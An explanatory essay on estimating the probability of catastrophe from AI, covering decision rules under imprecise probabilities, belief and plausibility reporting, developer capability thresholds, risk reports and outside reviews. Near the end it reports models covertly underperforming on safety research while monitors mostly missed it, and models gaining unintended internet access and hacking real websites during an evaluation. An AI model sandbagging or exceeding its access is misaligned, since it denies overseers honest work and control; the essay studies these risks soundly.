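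Elga considers several repairs. You could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains must be worth exactly $45 to you, and if your evidence can justify so exact a price, it is hard to see why it couldn't justify an exact probability. You could let your first choice narrow your range, so that after refusing A you think rain is at least 60% likely. But refusing a bet gives you no evidence about the weather. Or you could plan to accept B if you refuse A. Elga replies that when you are offered B, its costs and benefits are the same whether or not you were offered A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

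Some defenders of ranges reply that a worst-case rule avoids the trap if people think ahead. If you take A, you will then want B, since adding B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If you refuse A, you will later refuse B, since B alone could have a negative expected value. Your choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so you take both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not refute this rule, but adds that, strangely, people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

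A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how a worst-case rule can make people pay to avoid information. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other word on the tails side. Before you look at the tossed coin, the chance of heads is exactly 50%, so a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth taking. Then you see the word "true" facing up. The coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads is now anywhere from 0% to 100%. A worst-case rule makes you refuse the bet, because the chance of heads could be 0%. Seeing "false" would have had the same effect. Since you know this before you look, you would pay up to $2.50, the bet's expected gain, not to look. A safety team should be wary of such a rule because it can give them a reason to avoid seeing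 a test result.

Other defenders don't accept that refusing both bets is always irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people whose probabilities are ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a range might still correctly describe what someone believes even if no good decision rule existed.

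Elga's argument would give a developer limited help even if it succeeded. He thinks everyone should have an exact probability, but he allows that two people with the same evidence could rationally have different probabilities. One developer could settle on 6% and another on 8%, and they would then make different choices in the release example.

The two bets have a practical lesson for governments. Suppose one programme gains 15 units if AI is dangerous and loses 10 if it is safe, while another gains 15 if AI is safe and loses 10 if it is dangerous. A regulator that rejects every programme that might turn out badly will reject both, even though adopting both would guarantee a gain of 5. Regulators should therefore review policies together when they hedge against each other.

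### Testing plans instead of probabilities

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed an approach called robust decision making for problems where experts disagree about both the probabilities and the models. Analysts simulate how a plan performs in many scenarios, look for common features among the scenarios where it fails, and change the plan to deal with them. They prefer a plan that performs tolerably in almost every scenario to one that is ideal for a single forecast, and they try to make plans that can be changed later.

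The release example allows a small version of this. Suppose the risk is 1%, 5% or 15%, delay causes a loss of 2, 4 or 8 units, and delay removes either half or nine-tenths of the risk, which gives 18 scenarios. An option counts as tolerable if its expected loss is within 2 units of the best option's. Immediate release is tolerable in 11 scenarios, delay in 9 and the safeguard in 16.

The safeguard fails in two scenarios, both times because the risk is 15%, delay removes nine-tenths of it, and the loss from delay is no more than 4 units. The developer could therefore release the model with the safeguard but work out in advance how to withdraw it, and then study how well a delay would work. If the evidence began to point towards those two scenarios, the developer could switch to delay. The developer can find this plan without estimating how likely a 15% risk is.

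The count of 16 out of 18 isn't a probability, though, because it depends on which scenarios the analyst chose. Adding ten more in which the risk is high and a delay is effective and does little harm would make the safeguard look much worse. Choosing the scenarios and deciding what counts as tolerable still require some of the judgements that the method was supposed to avoid, although other people can see them. Being able to adapt later also helps less against extinction than against a water shortage, since a plan to withdraw a dangerous model works only if the warning comes before the catastrophe and the model can still be withdrawn.

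### Reporting ignorance separately

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would change what experts report. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. They could estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the sides they have seen. But they can be sure that only one of the six sides has a star, so the degree to which the evidence supports a star, which Lohn calls belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance.

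An expert on AI could report three numbers in the same way: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and the remainder, which represents ignorance. For the die, these numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is one minus the second. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

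Lohn applies this to the 2023 collaboration. The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics', but the two groups could in theory have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe.

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

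On these numbers, the groups agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the strength of the case against it. A policymaker who heard only "0.1%" and "25%" couldn't tell this. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups actually thought this way, and their written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly.

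The example depends heavily on how Lohn turns the three numbers into a probability. Leaving ignorance out amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence people have. Dividing it equally instead would give about 25% from the sceptics' numbers and 50% from the concerned group's. The 250-fold disagreement would shrink to a factor of two, even though both groups had reported the same numbers as before.

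Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% count as evidence against catastrophe, the experts' agreement is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 on no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the two agreement figures to add up to one. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

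| What the rest of each expert's certainty means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

The same two experts can therefore support a plausibility of 4%, 32% or 100%. The rules nearly agree if an analyst trusts each expert only 30% and treats the rest as ignorance. Belief is then about 8% and plausibility just under 60%. But both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence, and forecasters of AI risk have mostly read the same arguments. Lohn suggests a different method for such cases, one that works more like an average.

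Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that the methods can give varied and paradoxical results, and says that belief and plausibility, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". They may even be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice using. His aim is clearer communication, and he proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

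Those two questions are worth asking even if nobody uses the rules for combining the answers. Philosophers still dispute the underlying theory, which Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, prefers to probability ranges as a model of belief. But a developer who has to decide using a report of belief and plausibility is in much the same position as one with a wide probability range. Lohn warns against always treating belief and plausibility as the ends of a probability range, but a developer who did so with the concerned group's numbers would have a range from 0.05% to 99.85%, which includes every threshold in the release example.

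### Who has to prove what?

People who agree that nobody knows the risk still draw opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". They would reject restrictions on AI development because they think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the limits hurt some people far more than others. Restricting the release of open models, for example, would harm the companies and users who benefit from them.

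Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who must justify their probabilities and show that they aren't too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. They give less attention to why estimates might be too low, since nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions.

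Aryeh Englander replied that if the risk is so hard to estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their essay's claims that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander wasn't sure that restrictions were right either. He was happy to look for policies that would help if the risk were negligible, but thought they should also help if it were high. Scott Alexander calls the step from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine" the "safe uncertainty fallacy".

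Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments support only policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A government that follows this test acts as if the risk were at the bottom of the range, whereas a developer who minimises the worst expected loss acts as if it were at the top. In the release example, if the risk is zero, the safeguard still causes a loss of 1 unit and delay a loss of 4, with no catastrophe to prevent. Both fail the test unless they have other benefits. Better security against the theft of models might pass, because it would also stop ordinary criminals.

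Measures that people can support whatever they think of the risk should come first. But these may not be enough if the risk is 15%, and a government that refused to consider anything else would be implicitly assuming that the risk is low.

The argument about freedom is stronger than the argument about uncertainty, but it applies to fewer decisions. It concerns what a government may force people to do, so a company deciding whether to delay its own model can't appeal to it. Restrictions also may not be the only actions that need justification. Someone who releases a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and regulators usually expect a reactor's owner to show that the reactor is safe enough. Who should bear the burden of proof depends on rights and fairness, so a better estimate of p(doom) wouldn't settle it.

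### When the effect of an action is less certain than the risk

All of these rules can miss the more important uncertainty, which is how much an action would reduce the risk. The release example assumes that delay removes nine-tenths of the risk, but nobody has measured that figure for any real delay. The developer might use the time for safety research, or a less careful developer might use it to catch up.

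Suppose everyone agreed that the risk was exactly 15%. The safeguard would have an expected loss of 8.5 units, and delay would be better only if it removed more than 70% of the risk. If delay might remove as little as half, its worst expected loss would be 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 units, and a cautious developer who minimised the worst expected loss would now choose the safeguard. At a risk of 8%, delay would have to remove more than 87.5% of the risk to be the better choice. If delay removed only half of the risk, the safeguard would be better at every probability, because it removes just as much risk and adds a smaller loss of its own.

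A developer with a month for research might therefore learn more that is useful by studying what a delay would achieve than by trying to narrow the range for p(doom). The developer could examine records of past delays and staged releases, although none of these involved a risk of extinction.

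## What figures do AI developers and regulators use now?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back AI models in 2026, and neither company gave a probability of catastrophe as its reason. OpenAI's staff had found that a model was extremely good at breaking into computers. Anthropic's chief executive wanted better security and alignment before the company trained its next model. Both companies publish many figures, but most describe what a model can do or how often a safeguard works. The companies mostly describe the risk of catastrophe itself in words.

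### Limits on what a model can do

A capability threshold is an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to apply certain safeguards. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find flaws that the software's makers don't know about in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

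On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra met this threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but kept testing the model. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model.

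In August OpenAI used something like the worst-case rule from the previous section. It didn't know whether Astra was above the threshold, so it acted as if it was. The rule is easier to accept here than for p(doom), because a few more weeks of testing determined whether Astra was above the threshold.

The release decision is harder to check. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but didn't say how much risk was left. It published some figures for individual safeguards. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have even odds of success after about eight tries. Other safeguards might still stop the attacker, who would also need much more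 than a forbidden answer to cause severe harm. To get a probability of harm from the 91.5%, one would need to know how many people try, how often the other safeguards catch them and how much damage the rest can do.

Other developers' thresholds mix exact numbers with vague terms. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare the companies' policies in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A model meets one of the AI company Magic's thresholds if, among other things, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The time and the money are exact, but "a substantial chance" could mean 5% or 50%.

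Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new wording for two of them, on automated AI research and on new biological and chemical weapons. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes such policies "seriously" but no longer "literally". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers. Critics say the third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

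Companies have reason to revise their thresholds, because nobody knew enough three years ago to write ones that would still make sense today. But a company is most tempted to change a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it.

### Risk in words

Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the catastrophic risk from all its models. "Catastrophic" here includes existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February gave these ratings:

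| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages an organisation that relies on it | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | "Very low" |
| AI helps small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI helps better-funded groups make new ones | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment for a more capable model, Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). So the ratings can show whether the risk is rising or falling, but not whether it has doubled or gone up tenfold.

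The August rating comes from an argument explained in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment: misalignment it already knows about, possible unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere ("pervasive"), and possible unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents.

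| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in some situations | Low, rated together with harm | See left | Low |

Probabilities expressed in words are hard to multiply. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in the second row "very low" means between 0.01% and 1%, and "somewhat low" means between 10% and 40%. Suppose also that such misalignment, if nobody stopped it, would have a 1% to 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. The product is then between one in 10 million and one in 500, so two people who agree with every word in the row could have estimates that differ by a factor of 20,000.

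The ratings also combine the level of risk with uncertainty about it, which forecasters usually try to keep separate. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as concluding that its claims imply a "very low" risk, but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The company was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable than its best released model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell how much of the change came from greater danger and how much from worse measurement.

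The February report does use one percentage, in saying that Anthropic gives priority to preventing sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more relative to its present level. If that level is 1%, the threshold is an increase of half a percentage point, and if it is 15%, an increase of 7.5 points. A relative figure is enough for ranking dangers, since the present level of risk cancels out, but it isn't enough to support the report's broader claim that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low. In the earlier release example, the best choice changed at 2%, and people could reasonably call a risk on either side of that "low".

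### Outside reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of both reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research in February. METR was judging the argument, and the rating could still have been right.

The August rating for misalignment got a similar response. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident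 that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

A risk that is low because models have limited ability won't stay low for long if their ability is growing quickly. In November, a newspaper quoted Nikola Jurkovic, the review's first author, as putting the risk to humanity at 50% by 2030. That forecast is compatible with the review, because the review covers the models of July 2026 and the forecast covers everything that developers might build in the next four years. A developer's "low" rating and a forecaster's p(doom) often differ in this way.

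In November METR looked at automated research again, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

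Much of Anthropic's argument on misalignment depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. If that is right, the company would probably have noticed serious misalignment, so it is reassuring that it hasn't. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail too if this one is wrong. That would be a common-cause failure, like that of the two reactor pumps that share a power supply. Ord and colleagues' warning about very low estimates also applies, since most of the risk may come from the chance that this claim is wrong.

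Mowshowitz points out that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. The incidents weaken the argument that somebody would have noticed, though they don't show that the models were hiding anything.

In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, later warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence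 that it is. She said engineers should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

Mowshowitz raises a version of this objection against Anthropic, which lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or that it would catch the problem in time. He replies that a developer who designs its defences around eight dangers shouldn't take much comfort from being safe against those eight. Ajeya Cotra, who works on the risks of losing control of AI, raises a more basic worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

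### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller-scale research continued. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He did not cite a change in anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

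In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long six weeks without the largest training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median in its model was two to three days, so the world might gain about 6% of the six weeks as extra time to prepare.

Bostrom's examples in the section on decisions assumed that safety work removes either 10% or 50% of the remaining risk each year. At those rates, two and a half extra days would remove about 0.07% or 0.5% of the risk. The delay may help more by giving Anthropic six weeks to make this particular model safer. If that reduced risk as much as six extra weeks of safety work worldwide, which is a generous assumption, the delay would remove 1.2% or 7.7% of the risk.

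The highest of these four figures is about a hundred times the lowest, whereas someone who puts p(doom) at 8% should value the delay only a third more than someone who puts it at 6%.

### Limits on the risk itself

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability of harm of a given size, like the limits for reactors and aircraft. For example, a company could decide that its model must not raise the chance of criminals doing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which are based on tests of what a model can do. They prefer risk thresholds in principle, because people ultimately care about harm, not test scores. But because estimates of risk are much less reliable than tests of ability, they recommend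 that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose a company will accept an extra 0.1% chance a year of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. Its analysts estimate that a model able to break into one in five well-protected networks would add that much risk, so they set the capability threshold there. Testers may be able to tell a model that breaks into 18% of the networks from one that breaks into 22%. But if the analysts' estimate was wrong by a factor of five, as some reactor and Shuttle estimates were, the threshold will be in the wrong place however accurately the testers measure the model.

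Regulators haven't set a maximum probability of catastrophe either. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk, but the estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a risk matrix or a range of percentages. Signatories must also set out in advance the measurable levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable. These levels must refer to what the model can do, and may also refer to estimates of risk. In effect, the code requires the last step that Koessler and colleagues propose, but not the first.

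California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for probability. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The firmest number in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is the amount of computing above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, which is 10^25 calculations in training. Legislators probably chose this measure because anyone with the training records can check it, but it is a very indirect measure of danger.

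International standards for other products use a different order, in which people first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate the probability and severity of harm, and then compare the two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews these stages for the most advanced AI and identifies unsolved problems in every one. Researchers haven't reached a stable consensus on some of the science, partly because the technology changes so fast. Some of the developers' new safety practices don't fit the established methods and may even undermine them. In other cases, people agree on what to do but don't do it. For instance, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and it is hard to estimate the probability of a misuse that nobody has listed.

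### Building a figure from parts

Several groups are trying to produce the missing estimates by adapting methods from engineering and insurance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) borrows most directly from nuclear engineering and proposes a version of the method used for reactors. Assessors trace step by step how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, recording their evidence and assumptions. They then place each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity, rather than giving exact figures, and combine the results in a summary.

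SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to put numbers on the risk from cyberattacks that use AI. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine risk models, each covering a different kind of attack. The inputs are an AI system's scores on tests of hacking ability and estimates of how a system with those scores would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates come from human experts and from AI systems simulating experts. A computer draws values at random from these estimates many thousands of times to produce a range of possible results.

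The range is bound to be wide. If each of the four quantities could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the product could still be about nine times too high or too low. The top of the range would then be roughly 80 times the bottom. An estimate this rough may still show which step of an attack AI helps most, and so where to put the defences.

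Jackson and colleagues recommend a related tool, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each box is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. When analysts learn one of the facts, they use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues apply the tool to phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to trick people into revealing their passwords.

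Here is an invented path through such a network. Analysts think there is a 70% chance that a new AI model can write well-researched personal messages. If it can, 60% of attackers' messages will be convincing, and if it can't, 20% will be. Employees give a password in response to 10% of convincing messages and 2% of unconvincing ones. A stolen password leads to a serious break-in 30% of the time. Before any testing, the chance that a message is convincing is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. The chance that it gets a password is 0.48 × 0.1 + 0.52 × 0.02, or about 5.8%, and the chance that it leads to a serious break-in is 30% of that, or about 1.8%.

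Now the analysts test the model. A model with the ability passes 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 20% of the time.

| Result of the test | Chance the model has the ability | Chance of a break-in per message |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 70% | 1.8% |
| Pass | 91% | 2.0% |
| Fail | 23% | 1.3% |

The test changes the analysts' view of the model a good deal but hardly changes their estimate of the risk. The last step matters more. If the chance that a stolen password leads to a break-in could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the risk after a pass would be between 0.7% and 3.9%. The network makes this easy to see, so the analysts would know to study what happens after a password is stolen before paying for a better test of the model. Companies can also check several of these numbers, because many already send their staff fake phishing messages, but nobody can run similar checks on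 the steps that lead to extinction.

A network also contains only the events that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the central difficulty in estimating risk from AI. They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already does part of this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the time of day.

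In the simplest version of Carpenter and colleagues' model, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a random loss. Suppose underwriters estimate that a certain kind of AI disaster happens once in 50 years and costs $500 billion, on average. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year. With the model's simplest loss distribution, the standard deviation is $100 billion a year. There is an 82% chance that no such disaster happens in the first decade, and if the true rate were twice as high, there would still be a 67% chance. So the underwriters would learn very little from a decade without a disaster about whether their estimate was right.

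Carpenter and colleagues argue that the stories would improve on estimates that use only past events, which give no weight to new kinds of disaster. They also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, since a vague danger can seem less likely once someone has to write down exactly how it would happen. Their approach can't show how many disasters are still missing from the collection, though they hope that repeating the exercise will make the gap smaller. Insurers also have a reason to be careful about risks such as floods, because they lose money if they underestimate them. That reason wouldn't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

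### From a measurement to a catastrophe

Some facts about AI safety are easy to measure precisely. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse on certain work when it believed the work was for safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as research on making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap.

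If the items are independent, a team needs about 500 of them under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 95% confidence level. To tell 6% from 8%, it would need about 2,500 under each. A company that can run its model as often as it likes can easily manage that, whereas no one can distinguish a p(doom) of 6% from one of 8%.

It is hard to work out what the gap means for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's safety research, and that all of the AI's half suffers in the same proportion as OpenAI's tasks. The laboratory then gets about 19% less done. If safety work at full strength would have removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, then after five years the risk would be about 11% higher than it would have been at full strength. If it would have removed 50% a year, the risk would be more than twice as high. The two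 results differ only because they assume different effectiveness for safety research, which nobody has measured.

Even the first step is doubtful. OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and thought that in many of these cases the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly. The gap could therefore be much smaller on ordinary safety research. But it could also grow in the next model, because the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour and it didn't find the exact cause.
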